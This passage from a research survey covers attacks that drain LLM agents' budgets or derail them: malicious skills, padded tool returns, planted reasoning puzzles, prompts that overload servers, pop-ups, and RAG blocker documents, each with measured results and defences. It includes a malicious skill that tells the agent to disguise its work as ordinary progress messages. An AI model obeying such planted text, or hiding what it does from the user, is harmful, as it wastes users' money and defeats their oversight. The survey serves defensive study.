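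The attack can slow down other users of the same machines. A normal workload running alongside it lost 35% to 66% of its speed, depending on the model and the task set. The servers were handling 25 queries at a time, so these losses reflect a heavy attack rather than a single poisoned request.

### The same method in a working assistant

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) tested this method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, packages of written instructions and code, and its public registry listed more than 5,700. The researchers wrote a malicious skill that required lists of numbers before returning the latest BBC headline. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and had a command line and web search.

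| Skill | Input tokens | Output tokens | Session context | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,600 | 425 | 28,000 | Yes |
| 50 numbers, 2 rounds | 25,000 | 14,000 | 125,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 numbers, 3 rounds | 25,000 | 14,000 | 190,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 numbers, 5 rounds | 34,000 | 28,000 | 249,000 | No |

Dong and colleagues report a 6 to 7 times increase in the total context used per session for the two successful versions, but their rounded totals give 4.5 and 6.8 times. These seem to be single runs, so small differences mean little.

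The researchers attribute the gap between their result and the 65 to 658 times reported in *Beyond Max Tokens* to their shorter lists and the agent's behaviour. Part of the gap also comes from the unit of measurement. The earlier paper counted output tokens, and by that measure the increase here was about 33-fold in both successful runs.

The agent's behaviour did affect how much output the attack produced, though. When asked for 1,000 numbers, the agent made mistakes in two places, and the skill rejected the list. On the third attempt, it wrote a one-line program to generate the numbers and reused the result in later calls. This cut the output for each request from about 1,000 tokens to about 30. The agents in *Beyond Max Tokens* could not do this, because their test environment let them call only the malicious tool.

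The same freedom increased resource use in the longest version, where the skill required 2,000 numbers in each of five rounds. The agent failed repeatedly and concluded that the skill was faulty. It then tried the ordinary skill, searched the web, stopped stuck processes and retried the original service. The run lasted more than 11 minutes, compared with less than two for the 1,000-number version, and used about nine times the normal amount of context without producing an answer. A test that counts only successful attacks would omit this run, even though it used the most resources in the experiment.

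Dong and colleagues also describe an easier attack on OpenClaw, which they didn't measure. OpenClaw includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every model call, including skills unrelated to the task, so long instructions increase P in the formula above. A skill with 5,000 tokens of instructions would add 200,000 input tokens to a forty-call run, even if the agent never used it.

Whether the user notices depends on the interface. OpenClaw's chat interface shows every tool call, so a user would see the long lists. Its terminal interface shows only the agent's summaries, and the malicious skill includes instructions to phrase these as ordinary progress messages. Scheduled jobs show nothing. OpenClaw users have reported misconfigured automations that used 5.7 million tokens overnight without any attack.

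### What padded returns cost in dollars

The attack in *Persistent Billable State* comes through a remote service that the victim has already approved, and it relies mainly on making the agent's input longer. The attacker pads each page of results and invites the agent to request the next one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 sessions with models from six families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3.

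The simplest of the six designs tested repeats a fixed block of padding, and another changes its format to avoid detection. A third sends the agent back and forth among three tools, and a fourth prompts it to write long analyses. The fifth starts harmlessly and then increases the padding during the session. The sixth increases the padding on a fixed schedule, and each return includes a message that the result isn't certain enough yet.

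The dollar figures come from the 78 of 256 sessions for which the researchers had list prices. The 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average, and the most expensive cost $3.404. The nine normal sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. Fixed padding was the most expensive design, at an average of $1.43.

The most expensive attacked session cost 136 times as much as the most expensive normal one, but the normal sessions had a different task, so the attack may not account for all of the difference. The figures also use list prices, which ignore the discount for cached text. Still, they show that a poisoned service can make a job cost dollars, which adds up quickly for a company whose agents run thousands of jobs.

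The number of calls the agent made strongly affected the result. With Llama 3.3, all nine sessions with fixed padding ended within two calls. Their total input averaged 23 times the input of the first call, compared with 386 times for the design that started harmlessly and grew gradually. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, but fixed padding did more damage than gradual growth on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. An attacker who pads heavily from the start gains more per call but risks ending the session early.

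The average number of calls and the growth in input had a correlation of 0.79 across all pairings of a model family with one of the four designs tested on every family. The researchers also measured growth in 44 recorded attacks using only the first two to four calls. The most affected models had 4.06 times the average growth of the others in the full recordings, but only about 1.5 times in the shortened ones. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how many calls they made.

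### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

A host could avoid the repeated charge by deleting old tool returns, but the agent may still need them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured this trade-off with twelve small tasks of three tool steps each, such as adding up numbers or sorting records. They ran the tasks with GPT-OSS-120B through the provider Groq and with Mistral Small 4 through Mistral.

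The host kept earlier returns in full, replaced them with a short note of their origin, or compressed them into a list of facts. The compression followed fixed rules, so it needed no extra model call.

In one version of the tasks, each return repeated the facts so far, so the agent could manage without earlier returns. On Mistral, keeping the full history cost 35.9% more than dropping it and 30.0% more than compressing it. On Groq, the differences were 22.3% and 21.2%.

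In the other version, each return contained a different fact that the agent needed for its answer. With the history dropped, the agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. With compression, they completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, about as many as with the full history.

The experiment measured the cost of keeping history in short jobs that no attacker was trying to prolong. The median saving was only about a hundredth of a cent per session. By the formula above, old returns make up a larger share of the bill as a run gets longer, so the percentages would probably be higher in a forty-call run. Compression may also have been easier than usual, because the tasks used structured records and had exact answers. A host shortening a contract or a web page can't easily know which details the agent will need later. An attacker can exploit this, because the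 host can't safely discard everything a tool returns.

### Why one attack can have several amplification factors

*Persistent Billable State* reports a maximum amplification factor of 14,293, from a Mistral Large session with fixed padding. The calculation divides the total input of the session by the input of its first call. No normal run enters into it. With the symbols used earlier, this factor equals

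N + (N(N − 1)/2)·(T/P).

A session with more than one call therefore has a factor above 1 even without an attack. The factor is 32.5 in the ten-call example and 430 in the forty-call example. In the measured normal sessions, the median factor was between 24 and 55 for five of the six model families. For Qwen it was 1, which means its normal sessions typically ended after the first call. One normal GPT-4o session reached 209. With Llama 3.3, sessions with fixed padding had a median of 40, slightly below the normal median of 42.

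A shorter starting context also increases the factor. If P in the forty-call example were 100 tokens instead of 2,000, the factor would rise from 430 to 7,840, although the total input would be smaller.

For Mistral Large, the median normal session grew by a factor of 24, so the record session grew about 600 times as much relative to its start. This still compares the most extreme attacked session with a typical normal one on a different task. If the median session under fixed padding replaces the record one, the ratio is about 183.

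In a much stricter comparison in the same paper, Zhang, Xia and colleagues fixed each session at four calls and compared attacked sessions with normal ones on the same schedule, using actual cache discounts. They ran five sessions of each kind with each provider, and all of them completed the task. Fixed padding raised the cost to 1.25 times normal on Groq and 1.31 times on Mistral. Padding that grew on a schedule raised it to 1.19 times on Groq and 1.24 times on Mistral. The design with a harmless start cost 0.88 times normal on Groq and about the normal amount on Mistral, because four calls left it little time to grow.

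Factors of 1.31 and 14,293 can both be correct. Suppose a normal run starts with a context of 2,000 tokens, as before, and makes ten calls that each return 1,000 tokens. An attacker doubles the size of each return and keeps the agent going for forty calls.

| Comparison | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| Number of calls, relative to the normal run | 4 |
| Total input, relative to the normal run | 25 |
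| Total input, relative to the attacked run's own first call | 820 |
| Input over the first four calls of both runs | 1.4 |

The comparison with the first call measures how much a session has grown. A host can calculate this during a run, without a normal run to compare against, but can't use it to separate the attack's effect from the ordinary growth of a long task. The four-call comparison gives both sides the same number of calls, which isolates the effect of the padding but excludes any calls the attack would have added. The other results suggest that these extra calls are a major part of the damage.

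To measure what an attack costs its victim, a tester has to compare complete runs of the same task with and without the attack. More than one baseline may be reasonable. Yu and colleagues use both the original task and a version with the added tool and sentence but no unfinished work. The second baseline gives a smaller factor if the tool and sentence add calls even when no work is unfinished. Their largest factor, 93.88, is the increase in requests to the simulated apps, not in the bill.

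*SkillBloat* (2026) tested malicious skills on coding agents, using an automated search to find the rewrites that wasted the most tokens. One very simple task in Codex with GPT-5.5 normally cost $0.21 but cost $5.41 under attack, about 26 times as much. Across four combinations of agent and model, the best attacks multiplied token use by an average of 5.42 to 10.15, and the largest increase on any single task was 75.86 times. A search selected these cases, as in *OverServe*, so a typical malicious skill would probably waste fewer tokens.

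## How can an agent be made to think too long?

Padded returns and extra calls leave visible traces in an agent's history. But a model can also generate thousands of tokens that the user never sees before it answers or calls a tool. An attacker who lengthens this hidden text raises the bill and the waiting time, while the answer can still look normal.

### What hidden reasoning costs

Many current models write intermediate text, called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. In an agent, they can do this before each tool call. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, developers can't see these tokens through its API, but the tokens take up context space and are billed. In an example from a developer forum thread, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer uses about 3,300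 billed output tokens. Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, but customers pay for the full text, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking* page.

In OpenAI's example of a longer conversation, earlier reasoning is dropped from the context, so it is billed only once, unlike a tool result that stays in the context.

Developers can choose an effort level, which for OpenAI models can range from none to max, but within a level the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the input. The top level in Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* table sets no constraint on depth.

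Models reason longer on inputs that seem to need more work, but how hard a problem is for humans is a poor predictor of how long they will reason. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found in *OverThink* that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because each check may lead them to try again.

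An attacker can make a model think too long without changing its answer. If a web page contains both the fact the user wants and an irrelevant puzzle, the model can work through the puzzle in its reasoning and then answer from the fact. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this overthinking, because the output is longer than necessary but still ends normally, and distinguishes it from loops in which the model no longer moves towards an end.

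### Puzzles in retrieved text

In OverThink, the attacker can edit something the application will read, such as a web page or code repository, and can query the target model or a similar one, but does not change the user's question. The attacker starts with a type of puzzle that makes models reason at length, usually a Markov decision process (a calculation about moving between a few states with known rewards). A language model writes variants, and the attacker keeps those that use the most tokens. The text planted with the puzzle gives the model a pretext for solving it and is written so that the result barely shows in the answer.

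Kumar and colleagues used a generic version that fits into any page for their main tests. They tried it on nine models, using general-knowledge questions (FreshQA), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and reasoning problems based on long stories (MuSR). The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1.

| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
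| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% → 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% → 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% → 72% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% → 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% → 64% |

The attacked runs all used between 7,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens, and the puzzle largely determined that number. The factor of 46 is so high mostly because the SQuAD questions normally need little reasoning. The highest factor on MuSR was 12, for o4-mini.

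Results for other models varied more. DeepSeek-R1 used only 600 tokens on team allocation, up from 440. Accuracy on the murder mysteries also fell, from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 and from 60% to 50% for o3-mini. With about 50 stories per task, those drops amount to five to seven stories, so they could partly be chance.

Newer models don't seem to resist these attacks better than older ones. On FreshQA, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens under attack and o3-mini used 2,180, although both used about 560 without an attack. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. A version of the attack tailored to the page raised GPT-5's use to 15,500 tokens, about 28 times normal, with no loss of accuracy.

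Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in the files that coding agents read. Malicious skill files worked best, multiplying reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, by 4.3 in Codex with GPT-5.4 and by 2.8 in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17, but the highest average in its results is 12.7. All the finished programs passed their tests.

Reasoning tokens alone understate the effect on Claude Code. Its reasoning grew by only about 400 tokens, but its reported output grew by about 8,000. The coding agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles, so some of the wasted work appeared in ordinary output instead of hidden reasoning.

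Screening the retrieved text helped little. Three commercial or open-source detectors flagged none of the attacks, since a puzzle contains nothing harmful. Using GPT-4o to filter the text for relevance eliminated the extra reasoning caused by the tailored version, but accuracy on MuSR fell to 30%, half its level without an attack. The tailored puzzle is tied to facts the model needs, so filtering out the puzzle can also remove those facts.

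### Making an agent slow for the rest of its task

OTora aims to slow every step an agent takes after reading the attacker's page, whereas a chatbot may solve a planted puzzle once and move on. A short planted text first draws the agent to the attacker's site. The page there contains a long problem and a standing instruction that affects how the agent reasons from then on. The agents in the experiments wrote a visible thought before each action, based on the whole history, so the instruction kept influencing new thoughts.

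Li and colleagues tested this on shopping, email and operating-system agents, with 50 tasks in each setting. The attacker had full access to Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B and could calculate how each change to the planted text would affect their output. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the attacker could only send queries. The table gives average times before and after the attack.

| Model | Shopping | Email | Operating system | Reasoning amplification |
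|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s → 325 s | 30 s → 335 s | 38 s → 360 s | 9.7–10.8× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s → 310 s | 28 s → 320 s | 34 s → 345 s | 9.1–10.0× |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s → 170 s | 17 s → 182 s | 20 s → 200 s | 5.1–5.7× |

Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of normal, well inside the margin of error for 50 tasks. The amplification factors count only the agents' visible thoughts and actions, so they don't directly measure the effect on a current model whose reasoning is hidden.

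These times also apply only if the agent has already visited the attacker's site. Li and colleagues estimate the success rate of the whole attack by multiplying the share of agents that open the site by the share that then take in the material. They get 76% to 87% for the two open models and 30% to 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Those rates come from attacks fitted to each task. When the researchers reused a trigger from one shopping task on 50 others, success fell from 87% to 31% on Llama and from 48% to 19% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. An attacker who plants a page for strangers can't test it on their exact tasks, so the lower rates are probably closer to what that attacker could expect. Testing is also laborious, since finding the page's content took 900 trial runs of the agent.

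In *When Efficiency Becomes a Vulnerability*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked web agents through text on web pages, using only queries. They likewise found that the agents used much more computation but completed no fewer tasks.

### Rewording the request

The Sponge Tool Attack, named after earlier "sponge" inputs that made neural networks waste energy, changes the user's request instead of the material the agent reads. The attacker must therefore be either a user whose costs someone else pays or someone who can alter the request before it reaches the agent.

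*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send queries and read what the agent does but can't change its model or tools. One language model rewrites sample requests, and a second checks whether each version keeps the meaning and causes more tool calls. A third turns the successful rewrites into general strategies. The eight default strategies came from 17 sample requests. Once the strategies exist, each new request needs only one rewrite.

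The tests used 12 tools and 1,775 questions from 13 datasets. With a limit of 15 tool calls, the attack added an average of 1.0 calls for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and the averages for four other models fell between these. Raising the limit to 40 changed the averages only modestly. In the default agent framework, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 45.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 52.9% to 51.2% for GPT-4o mini.

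This effect is much smaller than a tenfold slowdown, and the paper measures tool calls, not thinking tokens. The effect still matters to an operator who sets a tight limit on calls. With a limit of 15, the share of runs that reached it rose by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 13.4 for GPT-4o mini. The agents tended to choose worse tools in the middle and later stages, which suggests that a vaguer or more elaborate request leads to detours that add up. All six models were small or mid-sized, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

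### When a delay is a failure

A research agent that works overnight can take ten times as long and still deliver its report by morning, though the user may pay more. For a task with a deadline, the same delay can be as bad as a wrong answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that is useless in practice because it needs several minutes to put an item in a cart.

In the OTora tests, the Llama shopping agent took an average of 30 seconds normally and 325 seconds under attack. Suppose a shop reserves its last ticket for five minutes while the buyer checks out. The agent would normally finish in time, but under attack it would choose the right ticket and still fail to buy it, because the reservation would expire 25 seconds before it finished.

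The OTora tests had no such deadline, so this run would count as accurate. To tell whether an attack causes a failure, a tester needs to know how long the agent takes and how much time the task allows, not just the amplification factor.

### How one request delays other people

An attacker can also target the service that runs the model. Anyone who shares the service may then have to wait, including people whose agents never read anything malicious.

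*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for short prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. The attacker sees only the length of each reply. An optimisation program adjusts a short list of numbers, converts it into a 20-token prompt, sends the prompt to the model and uses the reply's length to choose the next adjustment. The prompts needn't contain a meaningful question.

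On public services, the researchers measured only output length. They tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and stopped each reply at 4,096 tokens. For four models, a 10,000-token search was enough to find a prompt that reached this limit, which cost about 10 cents for Gemini. The others needed up to 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.2, which has no separate reasoning stage, was also vulnerable, so the attack isn't limited to models that think before answering. The researchers didn't try to overload any commercial service.

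The researchers measured the slowdown on their own servers. In one test, they ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four consumer graphics cards, allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens and sent ten attack prompts a minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes.

At that rate, about 40 attack requests are in progress at any time, even if the server doesn't slow down. If each request took six seconds, only one would be in progress. A model writes its reply token by token, and the server keeps intermediate results in memory until the reply is finished. Long requests therefore take up memory and processing time that other requests need. New requests must wait or share what is left, which slows everyone's replies and keeps each request in memory for longer.

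In the test, memory use on the busiest card rose from less than 4 GB to 8 GB after 80 prompts. The server then ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Li and colleagues report that, across their tests on private servers, throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal and the wait for a reply rose up to a hundredfold. A large provider has far more hardware and can spread the load, so we can't tell from these figures what the same prompts would do to Gemini or ChatGPT.

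A fairer queue can limit the damage. On a larger server, the researchers let each request generate about 1,024 tokens before it had to wait behind the others. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it. But legitimate requests for long answers also had to keep rejoining the queue, and several attackers at once could still fill it.

### What a cap on reasoning does to honest tasks

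The obvious defence is to limit how much a model may write. How well this works depends on where the limit is and what happens when the model reaches it.

On the small ThinkTrap server, capping replies at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. Service still slowed markedly with a cap of 256 tokens and stayed stable only at 128, which is too short for many useful answers, let alone for reasoning. A stronger server could handle a higher cap, but the test shows that even a cap that seems strict can be too high for the hardware.

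In the OTora study, Li and colleagues tested a limit on reasoning tokens per turn. They measured the average and standard deviation for the Llama shopping agent in normal runs, then stopped any run in which a turn exceeded the average by more than a set number of standard deviations.

| Limit per turn | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% |
| Average + 3 standard deviations | 80% | 93% |
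| Average + 2 | 70% | 84% |
| Average + 1.5 | 58% | 72% |
| Average + 1 | 38% | 55% |

The strictest limit cut attack success by 49 percentage points and honest completion by 45. Attacks that still succeeded used 8.5 times the normal number of reasoning tokens. This was possible partly because the extra reasoning was spread over many turns. The experiment didn't test a limit on total reasoning across the whole run.

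Ending a run is also the harshest response. A host could stop the reasoning and ask for an answer based on what the model has worked out so far. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a way to measure what this would cost. The method cuts a finished piece of reasoning after each step k, from 0 to the last step n, and has the model answer several times from that point. If P(k) is the share of correct answers, the earliest point with the best accuracy is

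k* = min{k : P(k) = max P(j), 0 ≤ j ≤ n}.

Reasoning after k* uses tokens without improving accuracy, so a cap set past that point saves money without lowering accuracy, while an earlier cap may make the answer worse. Since k* differs from question to question, any single cap will be too loose for easy questions or too tight for hard ones. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites findings that longer reasoning can lower accuracy when the input contains distractions, so a cap may occasionally help a legitimate task.

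If the model solves the planted puzzle first, it may reach the cap before it considers the user's question. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty reply.

They suggest setting the reasoning effort from the user's question alone, because an attacker can't change the question by editing a web page. This would suit a simple factual question, where a long calculation is suspicious whatever the page contains. It would work less well for a short request to check a contract for contradictions, because the difficulty lies in the document, where an attacker would also hide the puzzle.

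## How can an agent be distracted or made to give up without a new goal?

The material an agent reads can disrupt its work without giving it a new task, just as thinking too long or repeating a call can. Irrelevant text can make its answers worse. A distraction, such as a pop-up that looks like part of the task, can use up its steps. Planted text can also make the agent refuse the task or stop early.

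### Irrelevant text and worse answers

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy dropped sharply. Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built similar problems from graphs of the required steps, so they could control exactly which distractors they added. The distractors made models choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes.

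Both studies used short puzzles. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 11 datasets in *Lost in the Noise*, including two from TauBench, in which an agent uses tools to serve shop or airline customers. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the task without helping to solve it. The table gives the scores as percentages.

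| Model | Tasks | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Shop | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Airline | 53.5 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Shop | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 49.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

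Hard negatives were the most harmful on the shop tasks, but unrelated text was at least as harmful on the airline tasks. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 45%.

The researchers found that distractors received a disproportionate share of the models' attention, especially when the answer was wrong. Tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved results on clean tasks, but under noise, models with tools did worse than the same models without them. Lee, Jo and colleagues think that agents rely too readily on tool output and carry errors from one step into the next. A distracted agent may also search again and collect more irrelevant text, so distraction can raise costs as well as lower quality.

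Context length alone may affect newer models less. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs in very long contexts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the context had 200,000 tokens or 922,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The type of filler (essays, code or Wikipedia articles) had no clear effect either. However, an 11-point drop would be important if it were real, and an attacker who knows the task can write something more misleading than filler.

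Irrelevant context can also make a model think less, the opposite effect of a planted puzzle. *Reasoning Shift: How Context Silently Shortens LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this by putting Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems.

### Pop-ups and other side paths

An agent that operates a screen has to decide which buttons belong to its task. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal and a screenshot containing an unrelated distraction, such as an advertisement or a fake search result, and asked for the next action. The 1,198 screenshots showed pop-up boxes, search results, product recommendations or chats. With these four types weighted equally, GPT-4o chose a correct action 74% of the time and followed the distraction 9% of the time, compared with 37% and 28% for GLM-4v. The test covered single actions, so it couldn't show whether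 an agent would recover on the next step.

When the researchers tried to help GPT-4o read the screen by giving it a list of the available actions, its rate of distraction by pop-ups rose from 7% to 26%. In a small adversarial test with eight goals, they gave the button for accepting an offer a label that also suited the user's goal. GPT-4o then followed the distraction 39% of the time, up from 5%.

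*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested the effect of pop-ups on whole tasks. Each pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request and an instruction to click, and appeared whenever the screen had room. Clicking it only used up a step. The agents had 15 steps for each of 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 30 steps for each of 72 web tasks from VisualWebArena. In the table, "clicks" is the share of steps with a pop-up in which the agent clicked the pop-up, for agents that saw screenshots with numbered elements.

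| Model | Desktop clicks | Desktop tasks completed | Web clicks | Web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 52% → 8% | 78% | 50% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 6% → 2% | 62% | 64% → 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 18% → 6% | 70% | 49% → 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 95% | 44% → 6% | 78% | 54% → 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 95% | 58% → 10% | 77% | 50% → 49% |

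The last row shows why clicks alone are a poor measure of harm. The agent clicked on most of the pop-ups in both environments, but it lost almost all of its desktop tasks and hardly any of its web tasks. If an agent has L steps and spends a share p of them on pop-ups, it has

L(1 − p)

steps left for its task. Across all the models, pop-up clicks made up 92.7% of actions on the desktop and 73.1% on the web. That leaves about one useful step out of 15 on the desktop and eight out of 30 on the web, where agents could finish more than half of the tasks within five steps. The irrelevant orders in *Breaking Agents* did less damage than loops for a similar reason.

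The attacker in these tests knew what the user had asked for. When the researchers instead had a model guess the request from the screen, GPT-4 Turbo's click rate on the desktop fell from 92% to 34%, and it completed 38% of its tasks instead of 8%. On the web, GPT-4o's click rate fell from 62% to 8%. An advertiser who couldn't see the user's request would have done much less harm, even against these old models.

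Evidence from later tests is mixed. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), none of 25 attacks on multi-step browser tasks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks included pop-ups, hidden text and denial of service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each faced 24 attacks and resisted them all. With so few runs, the true success rate could still be around 10%, and only three of the Sonnet 4 runs used timed pop-ups. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes pop-ups that are better adapted to the agent because a language model writes them during the run, using the agent's last three screens. The agent can close these pop-ups, which makes the test fairer than one using a pop-up that cannot be closed.

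Ordinary interface clutter can keep agents from completing tasks. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven agents' performance on clean and noisy versions of 207 web and mobile tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance such as incoming calls, fake search bars and tiny close buttons. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had ten steps and three attempts, and a task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded. Completion fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% relative to the clean versions.

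The software around the model made a large difference. Two mobile agents, both using GPT-5.5, completed 40% of the clean tasks, but with noise one completed 25.7% and the other 8.6%. There were only 35 mobile tasks, so these figures correspond to nine tasks and three. Across the whole test, timing disturbances lowered completion the most, by 35%, compared with 16% for visual ones.

Even when an agent completed both versions of a task, it often took different steps. The number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other averaged 81% of the length of the clean sequence. Two clean runs would probably differ somewhat too, and the count includes replaced and omitted steps, so it doesn't measure extra work.

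An agent can also waste its steps on a task that has become impossible. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) added nine everyday problems to OSWorld and found that agents kept acting when they had no network connection or faced a login page without the password. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, completed 24.2% of tasks under normal conditions, 10.3% with pop-ups and 10.5% with a login page. The researchers trained the model further and added an "onlooker", a second model that checks the environment before the run and describes changes during it. This raised completion to 21.5% with pop-ups and 20.2% with the login page.

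### Documents that block an answer

Models often decline to answer, which makes a refusal a convenient result for an attacker. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) exploited this in *Machine Against the RAG*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for documents related to a question and gives them to a model. The attacker adds a single "blocker" document to the collection to make the model refuse. A business owner might do this to stop an assistant from summarising bad reviews.

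The first part of the blocker repeats the expected question so that the search finds the document. The second part starts as 50 meaningless tokens, which a program revises in rounds. In each round, the program tries 32 replacements for one token, sends the question to the system after each replacement, and keeps the version whose reply is most similar to a chosen refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses or what the other documents contain.

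The researchers tested six small and medium-sized open models on 100 questions from each of two collections. The system retrieved the blocker for more than 97% of its intended questions and never for another test question. Depending on the setup, the system failed to answer between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, even though the model usually received four clean documents as well. A plain instruction to refuse worked on up to 90% of questions, but a model that ignores instructions in retrieved text would resist it.

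Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. Against eight larger models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked between 0% and 13% of questions. Blockers made specifically for the target model stopped three of ten answers from GPT-4o mini, one of ten from GPT-4o and three of ten from Gemini 1.5 Flash. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that transfer rates were low partly because the blockers were made for other models.

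Rephrasing the question before the search cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%, but it also stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions when there was no attack. The optimised text is easy to spot because it reads like gibberish. Fluent blockers written by GPT-4 Turbo were harder to recognise but less effective.

A system can also fail to answer without openly refusing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies these "soft failures", in which the system acknowledges the question, stresses that the sources conflict and refers the user elsewhere. A user may mistake this for honest uncertainty, and an agent that receives the reply from another agent may pass it on as a finding.

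### Filters and hosts that stop the run

An attacker can block a user's legitimate requests by triggering false alarms in a model's safety filter. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes doing this either by adding text to the user's requests or by poisoning the filter's training data. The user sees only repeated refusals, though inspecting their software and configuration files can reveal the added text.

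Agents have similar filters for tool outputs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector that ends the run as soon as it finds a suspected injection. The tests used simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 50% of its tasks without the detector and only 21% with it. An attacker who just wants the task to fail could therefore write text meant to trigger the detector.

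Guards can stop an agent from completing many ordinary tasks, even without an attack. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful injections from 16 to 4 in 64 attacked runs, but completed ordinary tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32.

AgentDojo also includes injections intended only to stop the agent. They contain a request to stop, swear words, a CAPTCHA, a request to send an offensive email, or a warning that the text is illegal. None of them prevented the user's task more often than the benchmark's main attack, which tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. Under that attack, the share of user tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 69% to 50%.

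This doesn't show that stopping an agent is always harder than hijacking it, because the researchers tried only five simple texts, without tuning them to the model, while the main attack was the best of several they had compared. Some failures may also be unrelated to the agent's behaviour. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that AgentDojo sometimes overwrites information the task needs. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could complete the task even if it resisted the attack.

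Sometimes the host ends the run by mistake even though the model does nothing wrong. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (2024) describes a screen puzzle whose correct answer is the same word that the host uses as its stop command. When the agent types the answer, the host treats it as a command and ends the run. This attack worked on most of the mobile agents tested, but it is easy to fix by making the host separate commands from the text that goes with them.

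### One booking, three pages

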